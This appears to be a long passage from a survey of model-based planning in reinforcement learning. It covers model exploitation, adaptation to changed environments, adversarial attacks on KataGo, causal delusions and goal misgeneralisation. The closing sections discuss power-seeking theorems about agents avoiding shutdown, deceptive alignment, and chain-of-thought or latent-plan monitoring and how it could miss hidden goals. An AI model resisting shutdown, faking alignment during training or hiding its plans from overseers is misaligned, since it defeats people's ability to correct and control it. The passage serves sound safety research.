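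Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on a simulated running robot whose model was already an ensemble. With the penalty, CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, a modest gain given how much the results varied. A gradient-based planner, which searches more aggressively, failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it, so the ensemble alone had not stopped it from exploiting the model's errors. On a simple pole-balancing task, the penalty made little difference because the planners weren't exploiting the model.

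The simplest approach is to keep the search close to recorded behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates around the actions of an existing policy. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues started CEM from recorded action sequences, which raised its successes from 45 to 88 out of 112. The search reached about the same predicted cost as before, but in a region where a low predicted cost usually meant success.

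They also tried leaving the model out and executing the average of the 30 most similar recordings. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose one of the 30 solved at most 87. On Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems because the recorded agents went through the door at different times. Averaging also relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information it solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks.

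| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the model | Tricks that need one precise response | Errors that survive the randomness |
| Penalty for disagreement in an ensemble | Predictions based on little data | Errors that all the models share |
| Penalty for unfamiliar plans | Plans unlike the recordings | Errors in familiar situations |
| Search near recorded actions | Most extreme plans, by never trying them | Solutions that the recordings lack |
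| Round-trip check | Actions that don't match the predicted movement | Wrong predictions that match the actions |

The search can also exploit a penalty that comes from a learned network. Boney and colleagues argue that their noise-removing network avoids this because of how it learns, but other learned penalties may not. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success from 0.76 to 0.65 even with the round-trip check.

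## When the environment differs from the one the model learned

Keeping a planner close to its recorded data reduces exploitation, but only while the environment still behaves as it did when the data were recorded. A planner whose model was accurate throughout training can still fail later if rewards or dynamics change, or if other agents behave in ways that never came up in training. It can also fail if the model learned from people who had information the model lacks, or if the agent's own actions make its past experience a poor guide.

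### A reward that changes in one place

Planning ought to make small changes easy to handle. If a road closes, a driver with a map can cross it out and find another route, while a driver who has memorised the turns has to learn new ones. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a test. The environment has two exits at opposite ends, and training has three phases:

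1. Exit 1 pays 4 and exit 2 pays 2, so the agent learns to go to exit 1 from almost everywhere.
2. The reward at exit 1 drops to 1. The agent now always starts beside exit 1, in an area it can't leave, so it sees the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent starts from anywhere again.

An agent that plans with an updated model should head for exit 2 as soon as the third phase begins. The score is the number of further training steps an agent needs, with each step weighted by the share of test runs the agent is still failing, so a perfect score is 0. On a task where a weak car must climb a hill, a model-free agent scored 7,300. MuZero scored between about 2,240 and 6,120, depending on its settings, but it no longer learned the right policy when its search included a lot of random exploration.

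MuZero's search can't easily make up for outdated value estimates. The exits were 80 to 120 moves away. Each of the search's 50 simulations added only one predicted step, so the search stopped far short of the exits and relied on value estimates from the first phase. Doubling the number of simulations made little difference.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran a similar test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model from images, and neither adapted. Both train their models on a large store of past experience, and in the second phase most of that store still showed the old reward, so DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at exit 1. When the researchers emptied the store at the start of the phase, the model learned the new reward at exit 1 but forgot the rewards everywhere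 else. Neural networks often forget this way when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A planner that adapts badly can do worse than an agent that doesn't adapt at all. In a small grid world, a model-free agent kept going to exit 1 and collected its reduced reward of 1. Two of the three model-based agents mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing. The third, which predicted one step ahead and updated value estimates for randomly chosen states, adapted fully. Of the two that failed, one differed from the third only because it updated just the current state's estimate, and the other only because it predicted two steps ahead.

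Later methods are meant to replace outdated knowledge while keeping the rest. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old data only near the change. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) used separate models for different parts of the environment, which allowed versions of PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that monitors its prediction error and discards old experience when the error jumps.

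Adaptation can be fast if training has prepared the model for it. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to adjust a model's weights after a few seconds of experience in a new environment. The new environment has to come from a family the designers specified in advance, so we learn little from this result about changes nobody anticipated.

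### How much search helps in unfamiliar mazes

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested whether searching more helps a planner cope with a new environment. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, then placed it in mazes of a different kind. When MuZero planned with its learned model, searching up to 125 simulations per move helped very slightly, but searching further sharply reduced the score.

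The researchers then replaced the learned model with the game's true rules. Search helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Errors in the learned model can't explain this, because the search now used the exact rules. However, it still used a value estimate and a policy learned in the old mazes.

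Another experiment shows how much MuZero's search depends on its policy. The researchers replaced its usual search with one that tries every action equally, again using the true rules. Performance collapsed, even in environments the agent had trained in. In Sokoban, choosing whichever possible next move had the best value estimate was much worse than following the policy without any search. The value estimates were probably least reliable for moves the policy rarely made, and the new search included those moves.

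In these experiments, planning helped mainly during training, by producing better moves to imitate and more useful experience. Across eight tasks, agents that searched during training but not in the final test reached a median of 90% of full MuZero's score. In a new environment, search can't do much to make up for a policy and value estimate that don't carry over, and the agent may not need search if they do.

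### Opponents unlike those in training

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has the exact rules of the game, so it always predicts correctly how a move changes the board. It learned to judge positions and anticipate replies almost entirely by playing against itself. An opponent that plays very differently can lead it into positions that rarely arise in self-play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network without limit but had no access to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs.

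*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested defences by training new attackers against them. The table combines results from both papers. "Search" is the number of positions KataGo visits per move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo version | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | None | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
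| 2022, no defence | Ring | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on both of those attacks too | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
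| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

Searching more positions helps KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when searching 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. For most of a losing game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Its search concentrates on moves to which its network assigns a high probability and scores the resulting positions with the same network, so the network's errors also misdirect the search.

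Training on examples of an attack protects KataGo from that attack but not from similar ones. In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. The separately trained attacker then found another kind of ring, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

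Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and ring attacks still worked. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent with the same habits may never exploit a mistake they both make.

These win rates measure the worst case, because the attackers trained for thousands of games to beat one program. KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary play. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attackers' strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

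### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model trained on recordings of people can give wrong predictions when it starts to act, even if the environment hasn't changed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The recordings used to train a sequence model show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

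In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model correctly learns that

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{expert opens box 1}) = 1.$$

Now the model has to choose. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1. The true chance is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{open box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

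where $do$ means that something outside the recorded process set the action, so the choice carries no information about the box. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a delusion.

The delusion also removes any reason to gather information. Suppose the prize gives a reward of 1, the frog gives -1, and looking inside first subtracts 0.1. The deluded model predicts a reward of 1 for opening a box immediately and 0.9 for looking first, so it opens one without looking. In reality, opening a box at random gives an average reward of 0, and looking first gives 0.9.

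Further experience doesn't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues give a second example, in which the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's counts its choice of machine 3 as evidence that machine 3 is the best. This multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any other given machine, by 6. If machine 3 then pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of 3, so they are still twice as high after the failed attempt as before it.

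In one run of 20 rounds, the imitator chose a bad machine 19 times. In all three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

Standard reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it treats the agent's actions as coming from outside the model. Imitators can also learn to avoid it if they act during training and an expert shows them what they should have done. Recordings of the expert generally aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the imitator's mistakes. The problem is small when the observations reveal whatever the expert knew, as they would if the boxes were transparent.

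### Why adapting to many changes requires a causal model

The boxes show that a model that correctly predicts recorded behaviour can still be wrong about the effects of interventions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent must learn the causes behind its observations to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes.

A barometer reading usually falls before rain, but this correlation alone doesn't show that the weather moves the needle rather than the reverse. The difference matters if someone turns the needle by hand. An agent that is told the needle was turned, and still makes good decisions about whether to carry an umbrella, must have learned something about the direction of cause and effect.

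The theorem describes the environment as a network of variables that cause one another. A shift changes some of these variables from outside, for instance by fixing one at a given value. Shifts can also happen with a certain probability. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must decide without further training. If it decides optimally under every such shift, its decisions reveal the whole causal network behind its score, including variables it never observes. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced.

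Like the proof of the theorem on general agents, this proof finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, without seeing the barometer, and we tell it that someone will prevent any rain with probability $q$. If it switches to betting against rain at $q = 0.375$, the normal chance of rain must be 0.8, because $(1 - 0.375) \times 0.8 = 0.5$. Other combinations of shifts reveal how the variables affect one another.

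If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these shifts.

The earlier theorem on general agents varied the goals and assumed fixed transition probabilities. This theorem keeps a single goal while the environment varies. The resulting causal model also contains the information the agent would need to pursue other goals in that environment.

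The theorem's main limitation for planning is that it applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It covers a forecaster or a doctor making a diagnosis, but not a robot taking one step after another. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to sequential decisions, and Yamin and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a very broad range of shifts, and an agent that copes with only a few may have learned only part of the causal network.

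The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If several causal explanations fit the training data equally well, no amount of training on that data can identify the right one. The agent then needs to experiment, or its designers need to build in assumptions.

### When the agent's own behaviour makes the model outdated

An agent can also make its model inaccurate by changing how it acts. This happens easily when the model predicts several steps ahead from only the current state and the next action. The state five steps later also depends on the actions in between, and the model's predictions are based on how the agent acted in the past. Once the agent changes its plans, those predictions no longer apply.

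Van Seijen and colleagues measured the effect in a grid world with two exits. The table shows the weighted number of training steps an agent needed to learn the new task, either from scratch or after the first two phases.

| Steps the model predicts ahead | From scratch | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting further ahead made learning from scratch somewhat faster but removed most of the benefit of earlier experience. With five-step predictions, earlier experience helped the agent little or not at all. The multi-step models of Asadi and colleagues avoid this problem because they take the whole sequence of planned actions as input.

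Actions can also change the environment. If a navigation system sends every driver down a quiet street, the street becomes congested, and a model trained on earlier traffic will be wrong about it. Retraining should help, since the new data will include the congestion.

Ortega and colleagues argue that retraining can also make matters worse for language models. If a model's own text enters its next training set and the model treats that text as human-written, training will reinforce any mistaken beliefs that produced it. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it.

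### Planning again after every step

The main remedy for wrong predictions is replanning, which engineers call model predictive control:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Use the model to find a good sequence of actions over the planning horizon.
3. Carry out only the first action, or the first few.
4. Observe what happened and discard the rest of the plan.
5. Start again from the state actually reached.

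Suppose a robot has to travel 10 metres, and its model predicts that each full step moves it 1 metre. On a new, slippery floor, a full step moves it only 0.8 metres. If it plans once and takes 10 steps, it stops 2 metres short. If it replans after every step, it observes the remaining distance each time and keeps going. After 12 full steps and one shorter one, it is 8 centimetres from the goal, although its model still overestimates how far each step moves it.

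Replanning works here because each observation replaces the predicted position, which has accumulated errors, with the real one. Replanning doesn't by itself correct the model. MuZero replans at every move, but it still headed for the wrong exit because its value estimates were out of date. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls replanning a common but partial solution to model errors.

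Replanning can't undo an irreversible action. In the Sokoban corridor, an agent that pushes the box right can observe the result and replan, but the level is already lost. KataGo also runs a new search before every move, but the search usually finds the threat to the ring too late to save the stones. Replanning helps only if the model predicts the danger while the agent can still avoid it.

Slow feedback causes a different problem. Suppose a heater takes ten minutes to warm a room, but the planner's model predicts it will take one. If the planner checks the temperature and replans every minute, it will detect no change and keep turning the heater up, and the room will later overheat. Replanning less often would cause less overheating.

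Feedback can also correct the model too slowly. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent controlling a small car took about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in the car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulated car to the real one. An agent can keep replanning while it adapts, but many of its plans will be based on a model that is still wrong.

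Finally, the new observation may not reveal the error. If the reward at exit 2 had risen from 2 to 10, an agent that always went to exit 1 would never have observed the change. Rare events are especially likely to be missed, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that the most serious failures of a physical system may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

Language-model agents also miss changes of this kind. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) placed them in environments that changed partway through and asked them to describe how each environment worked. They gave the same description before and after the change in 36.3% of the relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%. The descriptions were mostly correct but incomplete, which suggests that the agents stopped exploring once they had a plausible explanation and then missed changes in whatever it left out.

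A planner can allow for such changes by treating the environment as uncertain. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that assigns probabilities to both the current state and the version of the environment it is in, and updates them as it acts. Visiting exit 2 could then be worthwhile just to check its reward. The planner represents each version as a change to a known causal model, so it would probably still miss changes that the model can't express.

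## Planning toward a goal the designers did not intend

A planner can have an accurate internal model, choose well among its predictions, and carry out its plan, yet still produce an outcome its designers didn't want because it is planning toward a different goal. Improving its model or its search then only makes it better at reaching that outcome.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It may lose its skills and stop acting sensibly, or it may keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous because a capable agent can steer toward arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

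### Training scores behaviour, not objectives

Even if we knew when training produces a learned optimiser, we wouldn't know what it optimises. Hubinger and colleagues point out that designers choose the training objective but can't directly set the objective inside the network. Suppose a network with weights $\theta$ always finds the policy $\pi_\theta$ that best serves its internal objective. Training then looks for

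$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{training}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{internal}}(\pi \mid \theta)].$$

An agent's internal objective affects its training score only through its behaviour, so any two objectives that produce the same behaviour in training score equally well. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and in training every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent enters a building with blue doors and red chairs.

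More informative data doesn't always help training select the intended goal. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that values button presses for their own sake presses just as often as one that values light, so both earn the same reward and training can't favour either.

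Training may even be more likely to produce a substitute goal than the intended one, because the substitute saves computation. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less thought, which leaves more for planning how to avoid it.

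Errors in a system's internal model can also hide a wrong goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and whose model wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. The robot cleans well until its model improves enough to predict that cleaning only moves the dirt, at which point cleaning no longer serves its goal.

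### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on simple video games with randomly generated levels, then changed the levels so that an agent pursuing the intended goal would behave differently from one pursuing a likely substitute.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually ignored the coin and ran to the end |
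| Maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with objects | Reward at a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Gathered all the keys before opening the last chests |

The agents still dodged enemies and found their way through mazes. In the last game, only chests gave a reward, and half the keys in the test were useless. The maze with two objects is a weaker example than the others because nothing in training determined whether shape or colour mattered.

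Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But varied levels help only if pursuing the unintended goal hurts performance in some of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests when a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, but makes long detours when it has 10 keys and 3 chests. Designers can add levels of the second kind only if they suspect that keys might become a goal.

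### Did these agents plan?

In the work of Langosco and colleagues, there is little evidence that the agents planned toward the unintended goal. They state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation. Their formal test checks whether an agent's path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward than as a fixed rule, and a network that had only learned "go right" could pass it.

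One result is evidence that the agent did not plan using the value estimate produced in training. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, whether or not a coin was there, so a planner that relied on it would have stopped at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of a network trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in a small area in the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time, so it had not simply learned the wrong goal. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted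 for the number of steps. Straight-line distance would not affect the choices of a planner that minimised steps.

The researchers found eleven channels, about halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese. Replacing the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the split in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a location the researchers had picked. The network therefore represents a target and acts on it, but neither study shows that it forms routes and compares them, as the Sokoban network does. A system can pursue a wrong goal without planning, although a planner could keep pursuing one in situations where habits would fail.

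### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A language model receives its goal in the prompt, so researchers can check how fully it pursues that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score possible with the model's abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

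They estimate the best possible score by testing each ability separately. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks, and random choices give 15 cm on average. If its skill at measuring blocks would allow 17 cm but it manages only 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

Most of the eight models the researchers tested scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The measure also can't distinguish a model that makes little effort from one that is pursuing something else.

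Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a competing goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, walk to a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. This closely resembles the keys and chests result, except that the prompt stated the correct goal.

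The researchers also used probes to decode the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from a bad map rather than a different goal, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so even random moves would often count as right. Changing the activations affected the model's moves only when the researchers changed them in every layer at once, so they have not established that the model acts on this map.

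### Why far-sighted plans keep options open

Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, and money or information helps with most projects. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is the usual reason they expect planners with very different goals to resist shutdown and gather resources.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim. Here is a smaller example than theirs:

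```
           +--> off       (stays off forever)
 start ----|
           +--> A <--> B  (can stay at either)
```

There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the states off, A and B. The agent collects its current state's reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is its discount factor.

| Off | A | B | Best choice if $\gamma < 0.5$ | Best choice if $\gamma > 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on | Stay on |
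| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Off | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off | Off |

A short-sighted agent switches off in half the cases. A far-sighted agent does so in only a third, because it will pass through a poor state to reach a better one. With ten connected states instead of two, the far-sighted agent would switch off only when the off state had the highest of the eleven rewards.

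Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average value an optimal agent could obtain from there, across many reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best achievable return from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, off has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and A has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

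The theorem concerns any reward function and every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a copy of every future a second action offers, and the agent can reach each set only through the corresponding action. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the second. A related result shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. It is only a conjecture that they would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

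### What random rewards leave out

An agent whose rewards match the last row of the table will switch itself off, regardless of the other five rows. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that facts about reshuffled rewards are little evidence of how a given agent behaves. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires an argument that training could have produced any of the other orders about as easily. But designers don't choose rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

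The paper also shows that the same counting can favor harmless behavior. It replaces the off state with a large cluster of connected, harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. With ten such states in the small example, the far-sighted agent would choose the cluster in 10 of 12 cases. Either designers can make most agents harmless this easily, or counting states is a bad way to predict what agents want. The second explanation is more plausible, and it also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

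Keeping one's options open also doesn't require disempowering people. Power in Turner's sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and those goals might include helping people.

Later theorems drop the assumption that agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected toward different outcomes by changing their parameters, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an extension to agents with learned internal goals. The maze network shows that researchers can redirect a real network, but retargeting worked less well the further a location was from the route to the top right corner. Training had made some goals more likely than others, a difference that a count over all goals leaves out. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not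 optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this as a caution against drawing conclusions about trained networks from these theorems.

The informal argument holds up better than the counting argument. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends the idea that power is useful for most final goals, but proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. In those cases, the idea predicts nothing. Tarsney expects it to predict more for agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. For weaker agents, it seems more useful to look at the particular task. An agent with a month-long project has an obvious reason to avoid being switched off in the second week, regardless of what most reward functions would favour.

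### Hidden plans and readable plans

A planner with a long horizon and the wrong goal might also behave well during training so that training doesn't change its goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Tests of behaviour alone could miss it, so being able to read the plan matters.

Researchers have induced language models to scheme in experiments and caught them by reading their chains of thought. This check could miss latent planning, which doesn't appear in the chain of thought. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but this is only weakly reassuring about today's far stronger models, and they describe monitoring latent planning as a significant technical challenge. A model may also be able to pursue a hidden goal without an elaborate hidden plan, since a slight, steady preference among ordinary-looking options could be enough.

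On the other hand, planning can make an agent easier to predict. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained networks to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40% when the network was given only the current state and action to 87% when it was also given the line of play MuZero's search had visited most. Access to an agent's activations helped only moderately, both for the recurrent Sokoban network and for an agent that doesn't seem to plan. This smaller gain may therefore come from activations being easier to learn from than raw images, rather than from a plan.

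Plans have so far been harder to decode from language models. Arghal and colleagues tried to predict GPT-OSS-20B's first five moves from its activations before it began to reason, and got all five right only 7% of the time. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route, but far too little for an overseer to rely on. After the model had reasoned, its next move was easier to decode (accuracy rose from 41% to 66%), but longer stretches of the route became harder.

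A readable plan also shows only what the planner's model represents. Chung and colleagues marked a random square and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. MuZero's plans helped, because its model had learned to predict the whole image. The activations of the two agents without an explicit model did not help, probably because the square had no effect on their reward. An overseer may therefore find nothing in an agent's activations about a side effect that the agent has no reason to track.

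An overseer can instead run the agent in a simulator and watch what it does, which doesn't require a readable plan. With an accurate learned simulator, this predicted the other two agents' moves even better than MuZero's plans predicted its own. When the researchers made the learned models less accurate, predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans, probably because unrealistic states disrupted the simulated agent's behavior. Even when a planner's model is wrong, its search still shows which moves it plans to make, but only the next few. MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan. Correctly predicting five moves toward a key also doesn't reveal whether the agent's goal is the key or the chest.
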